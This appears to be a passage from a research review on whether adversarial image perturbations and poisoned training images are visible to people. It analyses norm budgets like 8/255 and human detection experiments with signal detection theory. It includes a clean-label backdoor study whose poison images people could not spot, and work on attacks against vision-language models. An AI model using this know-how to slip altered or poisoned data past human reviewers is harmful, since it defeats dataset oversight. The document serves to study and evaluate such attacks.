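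| Norm | Size of the change | Correct, unaltered | Correct, made to fool the network | Correct, made to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0-norm | 4.5–4.9% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 | 6 (on the 0 to 1 scale) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity | 0.1 (25.5 levels) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The digits show most clearly that a pixel norm doesn't reliably measure what people notice. When an attack algorithm chose which pixels to change, changing fewer than one in twenty left people's answers intact. When a person chose the pixels, people's answers were almost always wrong. In the L2 experiment, accuracy was either 89% or 57% at exactly the same norm, depending on the perturbation. Sharif and colleagues point out that this matters for adversarial training, in which developers train a model on adversarial images with their original labels. If a perturbation within the allowed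 norm changes what people see, the model learns an answer that people would call wrong.

These limits were large, though. The L-infinity limit of 0.1 is about three times 8/255. The L2 limit of 6 allows a root-mean-square change of about 28 levels, and Sharif and colleagues chose it because they found no published upper limit for invisible changes. They concede that people might not be fooled at lower limits, although attacks on the network might then fail too. They also stress that earlier adversarial images could well have been imperceptible, since an algorithm may stay within a norm limit without producing the worst picture it permits. Their study therefore shows that not every customary norm limit preserves what people see, but it provides little evidence about whether pictures at 8/255 keep their labels.

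Sen and colleagues object that people notice changes in a normal-sized picture well before they change their minds about what it shows. They are right, so label accuracy is a poor test of whether a change is invisible. It is still a reasonable test of whether a change would get past a dataset reviewer who only checks labels.

### Few pictures and forewarned observers

Three photographs are a small sample. *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models (2025)* lists collections of human just-noticeable differences for compressed still images that use between 40 and 202 originals. The hypothesis is meant to hold for all pictures, so one counterexample refutes it even in a sample this small. But masking differs from picture to picture, so three photographs can't establish 4 levels as the typical threshold for FGSM, or a factor of 14 as the typical spread.

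Sen and colleagues also shuffled the trials only once and used that order for every participant, so practice or fatigue could have affected some changes more than others. This might explain part of a difference such as 37 against 62. It is a less convincing explanation for the whole pattern, which appears in several comparisons and mostly fits what vision scientists had found with gratings.

Each participant also decided how sure to be before submitting. Cautious people wait longer, which raises the measured threshold. *A novel bias-free approach for robust perceptual threshold estimation* reports that this tends to inflate thresholds when an experiment lacks stimulus-free trials, which would reveal false alarms. The attention checks in Sen and colleagues' study did not reveal them, since each contained an obvious change. Letting people adjust the stimulus themselves can also raise thresholds.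 In *New task–new results?*, a study of how people judge whether someone is looking at them, the average threshold was 4.7 degrees when participants adjusted the stimulus and 3.5 degrees when the experimenters chose it. If the same bias affected Sen and colleagues' results, people could see the perturbations at even lower levels than the table suggests.

A forced choice removes most of this problem, because the observer must pick one of two pictures even when unsure. Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017), in *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*, used this method on six photographs. They used several computer models of vision to predict which distortions of a given L2 size would be most and least noticeable. Observers then saw the original and a distorted version for one second each and said which looked more distorted. If the L2 norm measured visibility, all the distortions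 would have had the same threshold. Instead, the thresholds differed, with the largest gap for distortions chosen by models that imitate early stages of human vision. Sen and colleagues' conclusion about the L2 norm therefore does not depend on their looser method.

The participants in Sen and colleagues' study also knew to expect a change in pixel values. A dataset reviewer has no such warning and no original for comparison, and people who judge pictures one at a time miss many alterations. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting (2026)*, for example, participants flagged only 27.4% of the altered images at 8/255.

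### Norms as a conservative bound

Many researchers accept these objections and still use norms. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call norm limits a "highly limited" description of real threats, but value them because they are well defined. They argue that a model that fails against small perturbations will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks. *RobustBench (2020)*, a standard benchmark for defences, describes resistance to small perturbations as necessary but not sufficient.

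This argument concerns the model and hardly depends on visibility. If a classifier calls a panda a gibbon after a change of 8 levels, it has made a mistake whether or not people can see the change, as long as they would still call the picture a panda. Sharif and colleagues showed that this condition can fail at 25.5 levels, but neither study gives a reason to think it commonly fails at 8.

A stealth claim requires every change within the budget to be invisible, even if many invisible changes have large norms. Laidlaw and colleagues come close to asserting this when they describe the usual L2 and L-infinity limits as "near subsets" of the changes people cannot perceive. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds (2022)* treats 8/255 as an imperceptible limit for CIFAR-10 and 32/255 as clearly visible. Gilmer and colleagues, who are critics of norms, agree that a small enough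 perturbation is indistinguishable from no change, so the disagreement is over how small it has to be.

An L-infinity limit has to lie below the threshold for the most visible pattern it allows. In Sen and colleagues' experiment, the median participant noticed FGSM on the panda at about 4 levels, which rules out 8/255 as a conservative bound for side-by-side comparison. Even 4/255 would be too high, because about half of the participants had noticed the attack by that level. If people vary as much as the ModelFest observers did, about one in six would notice it at 2.6 levels. A budget of 1/255 or 2/255 might be low enough for this kind of fine speckle, but three photographs are too few to establish that.

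People can see some patterns that change the pixels of a plain grey image by only one level, the smallest change an 8-bit file can store, so no useful norm bound keeps every possible pattern invisible. A conservative bound is plausible only for a particular kind of perturbation, such as the fine noise from a given attack, and only after researchers have tested that kind on people.

Lowering the budget also excludes changes that people would miss. In the later version of their study, Sen and colleagues report that Inception V3 classified the cat as a lynx once the small central patch had changed by 20 levels, while the median participant noticed nothing until 35. A defender who considers only perturbations up to 8 levels would overlook that attack. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality (2025)* calls shrinking the budget "futile" because a smaller budget also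 excludes harmless changes that a good model should tolerate.

Some recent papers still use pixel-norm budgets but don't claim that people can't see the changes. *RAID (2025)*, a set of altered images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, uses budgets of 8, 16 and 32 over 255 and does not call any of them imperceptible. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer (2026)* uses 8/255, reports that a minority of its perturbations are perceptible on close inspection, and makes "no claim of invisibility". But according to Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, researchers often choose the budget, ε, arbitrarily and justify it by looking at a few examples. They instead set ε for each model, dataset and norm so that the attack cuts the model's accuracy to a third of its usual value. This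 makes attacks easier to compare, but the resulting budget depends on how vulnerable the model is rather than on what people can see.

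## Experiments in which people try to spot altered images

Researchers often test a stealth claim by showing people altered images and measuring the hit rate, which is the share of those images that people call altered. At a budget of 8/255, published hit rates for images shown one at a time range from 27% to over 80%, so they can support calling such perturbations either hard or easy to spot. Some of this spread could come from differences between the people rather than the images, because a hit rate depends on both what people can see and how readily they say "altered".

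### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

Suppose a suspicious reviewer calls 84% of altered images altered, and a cautious reviewer only 16%. The suspicious one seems to have much better eyes. But the suspicious reviewer also calls 50% of the unaltered images altered, and the cautious one only 2.3% of them. This second figure is the false-alarm rate, the share of unaltered images that a person calls altered. Signal detection theory, the standard account of such decisions, combines the two rates into a sensitivity index called d′ ("d-prime"):

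d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into the point on a standard normal curve that has that proportion below it. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1, z(16%) is about −1 and z(2.3%) is about −2. The suspicious reviewer has a d′ of 1 − 0 = 1, and the cautious reviewer has a d′ of −1 − (−2) = 1, so they are equally good at telling altered images from unaltered ones.

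The formula is based on a model in which each image gives the viewer an impression of how altered it looks, and this impression varies randomly from one image to the next. Altering the images raises the average impression by d′ standard deviations. The viewer says "altered" whenever the impression exceeds a cut-off. Moving the cut-off changes how often the viewer calls altered and unaltered images "altered", but it doesn't change d′. If d′ is 0, these two rates are equal. If half the images are altered and the cut-off is in the best place, a d′ of 1 gives 69% correct answers, a d′ of 2 gives 84% and a d′ of 3 gives 93%.

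False alarms are common enough to matter, since ordinary photographs also have grain, blur and compression marks. In the user study for *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026), participants saw each picture for two seconds on a 27-inch monitor and rated its artefacts from 1 to 5. Although they had practised on two clean pictures and two with obvious noise, 7.4% of their ratings for unaltered pictures were 4 or 5.

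Some papers ignore false alarms even when they have measured them. In *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), eight people saw single images and said whether each was original or modified. They called 91.5% of the clean images original, but 19% of the images altered by the paper's own attack. People who could see no difference would have called both kinds of image original equally often, so the 19% should be compared with 91.5%, not with the 50% that the paper gives as the chance level. The hit rate was 81%, the false-alarm rate 8.5% and d′ about 2.3, so these people could tell the images apart quite well.

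Any d′ calculated from published averages is rough. The averages mix people with different cut-offs, which tends to make d′ too low, and the model assumes that impressions of altered and unaltered images are equally variable. Even so, d′ is a fairer basis for comparing experiments than the hit rate.

### Original and altered images in turn

Laidlaw and colleagues ran the largest of the paired comparisons, with about 14,000 judgements of 2,800 pairs. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw one image for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second and then the other image for a second. They then said whether the two were the same or different. The originals came from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Some pairs were identical, and workers called 4.1% of these "different", which is the false-alarm rate.

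| Budget | Largest root-mean-square change (levels) | Called "different" | Rough d′ | d′ from a same-or-different formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 2 levels | 2 | 7% | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| L-infinity, 4 levels | 4 | 11% | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| L-infinity, 8 levels | 8 | 39% | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| L2, 600 | 1.5 | 8% | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| L2, 1,200 | 3.1 | 12% | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| L2, 2,400 | 6.2 | 51% | 1.8 | 2.9 |

The rough values come from the formula above. Strictly, a same-or-different task needs another one, because the viewer has to compare two uncertain impressions instead of judging one. A common model assumes that people say "different" when the gap between the two impressions, in either direction, is large enough. With c for the cut-off divided by √2, and Φ for the proportion of a standard normal curve below a given point, the model gives:

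false-alarm rate = 2 × Φ(−c)

hit rate = Φ(d′/√2 − c) + Φ(−d′/√2 − c)

A false-alarm rate of 4.1% makes c about 2.04, which gives the values in the last column of the table. These values are higher because the comparison adds noise, so people need better eyesight to reach the same hit rate. The budgets rank in the same order under both methods.

At 8 levels, people called 61% of the altered pairs "the same" and 39% different. The 39% is a poor estimate of how many of these perturbations are visible, because the workers were cautious about answering "different". Both formulas predict that if they had called 20% of identical pairs different, they would have called roughly 70% of the pairs at 8 levels different, with no change in their eyesight.

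Doubling the budget from 4 to 8 levels more than doubled d′ by either method, which fits Legge and Foley's finding that the visual system's response rises steeply at low contrast. Results at 4/255 are therefore weak evidence about visibility at 8/255.

The L2 attack at a budget of 2,400 was more visible than the L-infinity attack at 8 levels, although its root-mean-square change could be no more than 6.2 levels. The reason may be that an L2 budget permits large changes in a few places. (The same data allowed Laidlaw and colleagues to check a learned measure of image similarity, LPIPS, against people's answers.)

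At the lowest budgets people did only slightly better than guessing, but they still detected some of the changes. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes an L2 change of 1 on the 0 to 1 scale as barely noticeable to people. That is 255 on the 0 to 255 scale, less than half of the smallest L2 budget in the table. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour picture, it would change each value by about two-thirds of a level.

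The median participant in the experiment by Sen and colleagues noticed one standard attack on a panda photograph at about 4 levels. At that size, Laidlaw's participants answered "different" for only 11% of pairs. The tasks differed in ways that should produce such a gap. Sen's participants could keep going back to the original, whereas Laidlaw's saw each image once, for a second. Laidlaw's participants also saw a blank screen between the images, which removed the flicker that shows where two pictures differ when one directly replaces the other.

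People do better when both pictures stay in view. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), 26 volunteers viewed pairs of face photographs side by side and said which one was perturbed, or that the two were the same. They picked the right one 35% of the time at 4/255 and 60.8% at 8/255, compared with 11% and 39% in the Mechanical Turk study. Faces may also have made the task easier, because smooth skin does little to mask noise.

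The face study also reports a "Z-score" for discrimination, which averaged −0.39 at 4/255 and 0.28 at 8/255. These values are almost exactly z(35%) and z(60.8%), so the score seems to be the hit rate converted to z units, with no correction for false alarms. The paper treats a score near zero as threshold discrimination, but a 50% hit rate always gives a score of zero, whether volunteers called 2% or 50% of identical pairs different.

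Both designs resemble comparing a copy with a trusted original to check for tampering. An archive can do this when a file is returned, because it holds the master, but someone reviewing images from the web usually has no original. The results also count changes that would hardly concern such a reviewer. For example, one attack that Laidlaw and colleagues tested shifts a picture's colours, and at its largest setting people called 75% of the pairs different, the highest rate in the study.

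### Bird photographs shown one at a time

In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) asked people to judge single images, which is closer to what a reviewer does. They recruited 330 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each person saw 50 photographs of birds, each 224 by 224 pixels, and said whether each one was perturbed.

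Before starting, participants saw an unaltered photograph with one perturbed at 8/255, to show them what to look for, and then an unaltered photograph with one perturbed at 1/255, to warn them that the task could be hard. The test used ten photographs, each shown unaltered and perturbed at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, so 40 of the 50 images were altered. The perturbations came from attacks on one of two image classifiers, ResNet50 or DenseNet121, depending on the survey version.

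People almost always missed the faintest perturbations, but they judged most of the images at 4/255 to be perturbed, and over 80% of those at 8/255. Redgrave and Czajka conclude that perturbations as large as 8/255 may be "too easily noticed to be considered truly successful adversarial attacks".

That conclusion depends on the false-alarm rate, which the paper plots in a chart but does not give as a number in its discussion. With a hit rate of 80%, d′ would be 2.5 if people called 5% of the unaltered photographs perturbed, 1.7 if they called 20% perturbed, and 0.8 if they called half of them perturbed. However, the results at 1/255 make a high rate unlikely. If people almost always missed the perturbation at that level, they rarely called those images perturbed, and they should have called unaltered images perturbed even less often. A false-alarm rate of 10% or less would put d′ at 2.1 or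 more.

So these participants could see the perturbations at 8/255 well without an original next to the image. But memory may have helped them, because each bird came up five times over several minutes, and anyone who remembered a clean version could compare the others with it. Web collections also contain repeated copies of popular pictures, so a reviewer could get the same help if an altered copy appeared near an unaltered one. When there are no such copies, the study probably overstates what a reviewer would notice.

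Redgrave and Czajka also say that untrained people could spot the cause of most model failures at 8/255. The participants weren't experts, but the researchers had told them to look for perturbations and shown them examples, help that someone who runs a classifier day to day hasn't had.

### A mixed set with half the images altered

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* introduces M-Attack-V2, an attack that makes models that process both images and text misdescribe an image. In the paper's first test of visibility, participants saw 50 images in random order, 25 of them altered, and labelled each one "perturbed" or "clean". The paper reports the percentage of each type that participants labelled correctly, averaged over ten groups of users. The false-alarm rate is 100% minus the figure for clean images.

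| Budget | Altered images called perturbed | Clean images called clean | False-alarm rate | Rough d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 27.4% | 93.1% | 6.9% | 0.9 |
| 16/255 | 42% | 98% | 2% | 1.9 |

Doubling the perturbation budget raised the hit rate by about half, but it doubled d′ because false alarms fell at the same time. People probably became stricter about calling an image altered once they had seen some strong perturbations and knew what to look for. With fainter perturbations, they were less sure and suspected more of the clean images.

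The paper points out that 58% of the images perturbed at 16/255 passed the human check, but 98% of the clean images did. If the perturbation were invisible, the two rates would be about the same. At 8/255, 72.6% of the perturbed images and 93.1% of the clean ones passed, so the attack is harder to see at this budget, but people still sometimes noticed it.

The d′ for 16/255 is less certain than the one for 8/255. With 25 clean images per participant, a false-alarm rate of 2% is one mistake for every two participants, and small changes in such a low rate have a large effect on z. The paper reports a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points between groups. Raising the false-alarm rate by that amount would give a d′ of 1.6, and lowering it would give 2.5.

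This design resembles an audit in which someone has warned the reviewer about tampering and half of the images are altered. In ordinary review, altered images are far rarer and the reviewer gets tired, and both tend to lower the hit rate.

### Tests in which people must choose

In a second test in the same paper, ten participants each saw 40 images, ten from each of four attacks, all at 16/255. Every image was altered, but the researchers told participants that exactly half were and asked them to select the 20 that looked most perturbed. The table also gives the perturbation sizes, converted from the paper's L2 figures.

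| Attack | Root-mean-square change (levels) | Selected as perturbed |
|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 14.5 | 84% |
| SSA-CWA | 15.3 | 54% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 11.2 | 32% |
| M-Attack | 9.2 | 30% |

These percentages measure how visible each attack was relative to the other three, not how often people detected it. Since everyone had to select half of the images, the four figures must average 50%, however visible the perturbations are. The attacks would each have scored about 50% if all four had been invisible or equally obvious. M-Attack-V2 scored 32% because people found AnyAttack and SSA-CWA more obvious, and the same images would have scored higher against subtler attacks. The test also has no false-alarm rate because it included no unaltered images.

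The test does usefully rank attacks at a fixed budget. AnyAttack and SSA-CWA have the same L-infinity limit and nearly the same root-mean-square change, with SSA-CWA's slightly larger, yet people selected AnyAttack far more often. This shows that the arrangement of a perturbation matters even among real attacks, as the vision science predicts. The gap between 30% and 32% is too small to rank M-Attack against M-Attack-V2, given standard deviations of 8 to 10 points. Similarly, a reviewer asked to discard a fixed share of a collection, choosing the worst-looking items, will always discard something, and the choice depends on what else is in the collection.

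A forced-choice test can also measure detection if it includes unaltered images. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026), researchers told 20 people what backdoor patterns typically look like, then showed them groups of five images, each with one poison image and four clean ones. The participants picked out the poison image no more often than the one time in five expected from guessing.

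This is stronger evidence of stealth than a low hit rate. Participants had to pick one image in every group, so they couldn't answer "clean" whenever they were unsure. The task resembles reviewing a batch when you know that one-fifth of it is poisoned, which is easier than most real review, and people still failed. The result applies only to the patterns this method produces, but it shows that a warning and a description of what to look for don't always help.

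### Hiding perturbations in texture

In *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight*, Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues (2020) tested the prediction that texture helps hide a perturbation. They made two adversarial images from each of 80 ImageNet photographs. One came from the Basic Iterative Method (BIM), a standard attack that spreads its changes over the whole picture, and the other from a variant that concentrates the changes where the grey values vary a lot from pixel to pixel.

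Thirty-five participants saw all 240 pairs in random order. A third of the pairs showed the original next to itself, a third showed it next to the BIM version and a third next to the texture version. Each pair stayed on the screen for five seconds, and participants then had unlimited time to answer "Identical" or "Different".

Participants called nearly all of the identical pairs identical. On average, they gave that answer less than half the time for the BIM images and more than half the time for the texture images. This difference was very large compared with the variation between participants (Cohen's d, which measures the gap between two averages and is unrelated to d′, was about 2.29). The prediction about texture therefore holds for photographs as well as gratings.

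However, the study doesn't support the stronger claim that its perturbations were invisible. Göpfert and colleagues write that people did not perceive the texture images as different from the originals, but their own statistical test showed that participants called these pairs identical significantly less often than pairs that really were identical. Two of their other tests compare the answers with 50%, but that can't show the perturbations were invisible, because someone who can't see a perturbation will answer "Identical" nearly every time. They concede elsewhere that the method leaves some faint artefacts, particularly around strong edges.

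The study also can't be used to judge a budget such as 8/255, because Göpfert and colleagues set ε to 1.0, the whole range of pixel values, and let each attack run until the classifier was 99% sure of a wrong answer. Reaching high confidence tends to require a stronger perturbation than merely causing a mistake. An attack confined to part of the picture must also change the pixels there more. In one illustration, an attack needed 14 rounds when it could use much of the picture and 86 when it could use very little. In this experiment, texture mostly hid these larger changes.

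As in the other paired designs, participants could see the original image, like an investigator who has it. If people often miss a perturbation in those conditions, they should miss it more often without the original. The result therefore suggests that reviewers who lack the original will often miss such perturbations, even though the perturbations were not invisible.

### Why the hit rates at 8/255 disagree

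The two single-image studies disagree the most. At 8/255, people called over 80% of the bird photographs perturbed, but only 27.4% of the M-Attack-V2 images. Different cut-offs for calling an image perturbed can't account for this. For the two groups to have the same d′, the people who saw the birds would have had to call about 48% of the unaltered photographs perturbed, which is unlikely because they almost always missed the perturbations at 1/255. Either they were better able to see the perturbations, or the perturbations were easier to see, and there are reasons to suspect both.

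Training probably helped participants spot the changes. Redgrave and Czajka showed their participants a clear example at the strongest budget in the test, whereas the M-Attack-V2 paper doesn't mention showing any examples. Someone who has never seen an adversarial perturbation may notice a faint texture and assume the camera caused it. The repeated birds also helped, since a participant who had seen a clean version could use it to judge whether a speckled background was part of the photograph.

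The attacked model also matters, because it shapes the pattern. According to Göpfert and colleagues, people who look at a number of examples quickly learn to recognise patterns typical of a particular network. Each version of the bird survey used attacks on a single classifier, so the 40 perturbations a participant saw may have looked alike. M-Attack-V2 instead attacks four vision encoders at once, and it doesn't change every value by the full amount allowed. At a limit of 8/255, its root-mean-square change is about 6.4 levels, compared with 8 for an attack that moved every value to the limit.

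The attacks in the Mechanical Turk study targeted classifiers hardened by adversarial training. Redgrave and Czajka mention earlier findings that hardened classifiers give more interpretable maps of the pixels that influence them. Perturbations aimed at such a classifier may therefore follow the shapes of objects more closely than ordinary speckle does. This could make them easier to see, because a coherent shape stands out more on a plain background, or harder, because an object's own edges can mask it.

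Image content could have an effect in the same direction as training. Photographs of birds often have open sky, water or a blurred background, where masking is weakest. The M-Attack-V2 images came from a general collection with a wider mix of scenes, assembled for a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks. Göpfert's results show that moving a perturbation between smooth and busy areas can change most people's answers, so the difference in content could matter. But neither single-image study reports its results separately for smooth and textured pictures.

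Resolution and viewing conditions are harder to assess. The bird photographs were 224 pixels wide, and people took the survey online on their own screens. If the survey page enlarged the pictures, the fine noise would have been easier to see, but we can't correct for this because neither paper reports the viewing distance or the size of the images on the screen.

Exposure time in the paired studies ranged from one second per image in the Mechanical Turk study to five seconds per pair in Göpfert's. A person can look directly at perhaps three or four places in one second, so the shorter limit probably kept the 39% down. The one-second limit may still be the most realistic part of that design, since a reviewer with many thousands of images can't spend much longer on each. The single-image studies describe no time limit, so a difference in exposure is less likely to explain the gap between their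 results.

These explanations are plausible, but we can't tell from the studies how much each one contributes, because the studies differ in nearly all of these respects at once. An experiment could settle some of this fairly easily by showing the same altered images to separate groups, with and without training examples, and never showing anyone two versions of the same picture. Fazlija (2025) has published material that would make such work easier: a browser-based template for collecting judgements, analysis scripts, and a set of 3,000 real and 7,000 adversarial images with over 34,000 human ratings. Researchers need the real images to calculate a false-alarm rate.

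## Experiments on whether faint perturbations change what people think an image shows

An annotator who doesn't notice tampering may still be influenced by it. Hit rates measure only whether people notice that a picture was altered. A perturbation might also change the label people give, or slightly bias their choice when they must pick one of two answers. These effects can occur separately. Only changed labels affect a label check, so a bias in forced choices matters to it only if the bias is strong enough to change some labels.

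### Pictures shown for a fraction of a second

People rarely mistake a cat for a dog, so a weak influence on their answers is hard to measure. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) made mistakes more common by showing each picture for only 63 or 71 milliseconds. High-contrast random patterns followed for a fifth of a second to limit further processing of the picture. The 38 participants then pressed one of two buttons to choose between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage.

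The L-infinity limit was 32/255, four times the common 8/255. The researchers wanted perturbations that people could notice on the screen but that would not change the label chosen by someone with unlimited time. They designed each one to make ten neural networks choose the wrong class of the pair, such as "dog" for a cat.

A perturbation could cause mistakes just by degrading the image. To control for this, Elsayed and colleagues also turned the same perturbation upside down before adding it, which preserves its norms. On two networks not used to make the perturbations, the upside-down version changed at most 1.5% of the answers, while the upright version succeeded as an attack 57% to 89% of the time. People also made more errors with the upright version, but the difference was much smaller. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence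 both human and machine perception*, later estimated this difference at 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval). Not every participant showed the effect. The supplement to Elsayed and colleagues reports that 22 of 35 participants did worse with the upright version for cats and dogs, 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 for vegetables.

In some trials, neither answer on offer was correct. Participants might see an aeroplane, perturbed by up to 40 levels towards "dog", and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". In all three groups of pictures, they chose the targeted class more than half the time. Simply degrading the picture would not favour one wrong answer over the other, so the perturbation must contain something that people associate with the target.

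Elsayed and colleagues say that their perturbations generally do not change the answer of someone who can look for as long as they like. Veerabadran and colleagues tested this for cats and dogs and found errors on 13.5% of the adversarial images and 8.9% of the controls. Perturbations of up to 32 levels therefore caused about one extra error per 22 images, even without time pressure. They suggest that perturbations this large may cover details that distinguish the two animals.

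### Choosing the more cat-like picture

The same team, at Google and Google DeepMind, then ran experiments with smaller perturbations and no time limit. Participants saw two altered versions of one photograph side by side and answered a question such as which looked more cat-like. They had to choose even if the photograph showed something unrelated, such as an omelette. Elsayed and Mozer (2024), in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, report that participants typically felt their choices were arbitrary.

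The researchers used budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels in three experiments. The table shows how often people chose the version the networks also favoured. Guessing would give 50%.

| What the two versions were | Participants | Average over the four budgets (95% interval) | Effect size at 2 levels (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat made more cat-like to networks, and the same cat made less so | 389 | 53–55% | 0.18 |
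| A picture perturbed towards "cat", and the same picture with that perturbation mirrored | 396 | 55–57% | 0.20 |
| A picture perturbed towards "cat", and the same picture perturbed towards "truck" | 389 | 55–57% | 0.18 |

(The classes are examples, since each experiment used several.)

The bias grew with the budget. Veerabadran and colleagues chart the rate for each budget but give only one in the text, 52% at 2 levels in the experiment with two targets. Given that experiment's average, the rates at 4, 8 and 16 levels must average roughly 56% to 59%. The effect sizes at 2 levels were nearly the same in the other two experiments, so their rates were probably also close to 52%. All three rates at 2 levels were reliably above chance. At the same budget, a neural network not used to make the perturbations chose the expected picture 85.3% of the time.

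The experiment with two targets is the most convincing because participants saw the same pair of pictures under both questions, and their answers shifted with the question. A general preference for the sharper or more distorted picture cannot explain that shift. In the first experiment, by contrast, a perturbation could make a cat look more cat-like just by sharpening it. In the second, the unmirrored versions looked more distorted, although a further check indicated that people were not choosing on that basis.

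A bias of 2 percentage points is too small to detect in one person. Each participant made 96 choices that counted, or 24 per budget if the researchers divided them evenly. With 24 choices, guessing alone would spread individual scores by about 10 points either side of 50%, so detecting the effect took hundreds of participants.

The perturbations may also have been more effective than those of an ordinary attack. Because participants used their own screens, the researchers designed the perturbations to keep working when the picture was rotated, resized or shifted, which probably favours coarse patterns over fine speckle. The arrangement of the changes mattered too. In a further experiment at 16 levels, people preferred images made with self-attention networks, which compare distant parts of a picture directly, to images made with convolutional networks, which build up from small neighbourhoods.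 The self-attention perturbations contained more edges, and people tended to prefer the image in each pair whose perturbation had stronger edges.

### Guessing the machine's answer

People might be able to guess a machine's label for an adversarial image if the image contains features of the labeled class. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) told participants that a machine had named each picture and asked them to guess the name. Many of the pictures were abstract patterns that a network labels "bagel" or "pinwheel", and others were altered digits, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and objects with misleading textures. Most were not faintly perturbed photographs.

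When people chose between a random label and the machine's label for a pattern, they picked the machine's label 74% of the time, and 98% of them did better than chance. Agreement stayed above chance in all eight experiments, including one that just asked "What is this?" Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition is a reliable guide to how machines classify images.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that counting the people who beat chance exaggerates the agreement. With 48 pictures and 48 possible labels, a person who guesses will match the machine about once, so two matches were enough to count as agreement. On that count, about 90% of participants agreed with the machine, but so would 45% of blindfolded ones. Not one of 335 participants matched the machine on half of the pictures. The reanalysis reports average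 agreement instead:

| Pictures | Answer options | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns | Machine's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% |
| Patterns | Machine's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterns | All 48 labels | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Altered digits | The nine wrong digits | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a patch of noise | Machine's label or a random one | 73.5% | 50% |
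| Objects with misleading textures | Machine's label or a random one | 59.6% | 50% |

Dujmović and colleagues then showed that people's agreement with the network depends heavily on the answer options. The network labels one pattern, a fluorescent orange curve, a "volcano". They offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as the alternatives, since all of these can share that feature. With such options for ten patterns, agreement was 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, compared with 49.8% with random alternatives. Agreement also depended on the images chosen for the same ten categories. It was well above chance with the most recognisable patterns and below chance with the least recognisable. People did no better than chance on new images resembling television static, which were made to fool two standard networks.

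Both sides accept that agreement is often above chance, but they disagree about how strong it is and what causes it. The critics have the better case on both points, because people can use colour and rough shape to rule out unlikely answers without recognising anything. The two sides are closer than they seem on perturbed photographs. Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in the panda photograph, even in a forced choice. The later 52% result suggests that faint perturbations can leave some trace of the target, but far too little for a person to name it.

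Zhou and Firestone also distinguish looking like something from looking to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone thinking it is one. Participants who must choose the more cat-like omelette are judging resemblance, whereas someone checking an image's label is judging what the image shows.

### Perturbations that do change the label

If the norm bound is large enough, a perturbation within it can change the label people give an image. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, using handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection. They altered some digits with a program and others by hand. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. The researchers counted a label as changed if at least 70% of people chose the same new digit.

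| L-infinity budget | Changed label, altered by program | Changed label, altered by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (76.5 levels) | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 (102 levels) | 37% | 88% |

No unaltered digit met this criterion. Another version of the program, which limited the number of changed pixels instead, succeeded on 55% of digits by changing about 26 pixels on average.

These budgets are ten to thirteen times 8/255, but researchers had used them to test defences. One defence was mathematically proven to keep at least 87% accuracy on the test digits under any perturbation up to 0.4. It matched the labels people gave on 63% of the program's images and 12% of the hand-made ones. The proof was correct, but it measured accuracy against the original labels, even when people now saw a different digit.

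A better distance measure would not easily solve this. An ideal measure would always place pictures with the same label closer together than pictures with different labels. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building one is as hard as building a perfect classifier, since anyone who had it could label a new picture by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

Perturbations can also change how people label photographs of ordinary size. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed people 224 by 224 pixel photographs for 200 milliseconds and asked which of nine animal categories each one showed. The largest of the main L2 budgets was 30 with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, which allows a root-mean-square change of about 20 levels on the 0 to 255 scale. Perturbations made with an adversarially trained network changed about 90% of the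 answers, and when the perturbations targeted a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time. Perturbations of the same size from an ordinary network had almost no effect. Random noise also had little effect, raising errors from 11.6% to 13.4% according to the supplement, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*. The supplement also reports that, at a budget of 20, the effect of the adversarially trained networks persisted when people saw the pictures for up to 800 milliseconds.

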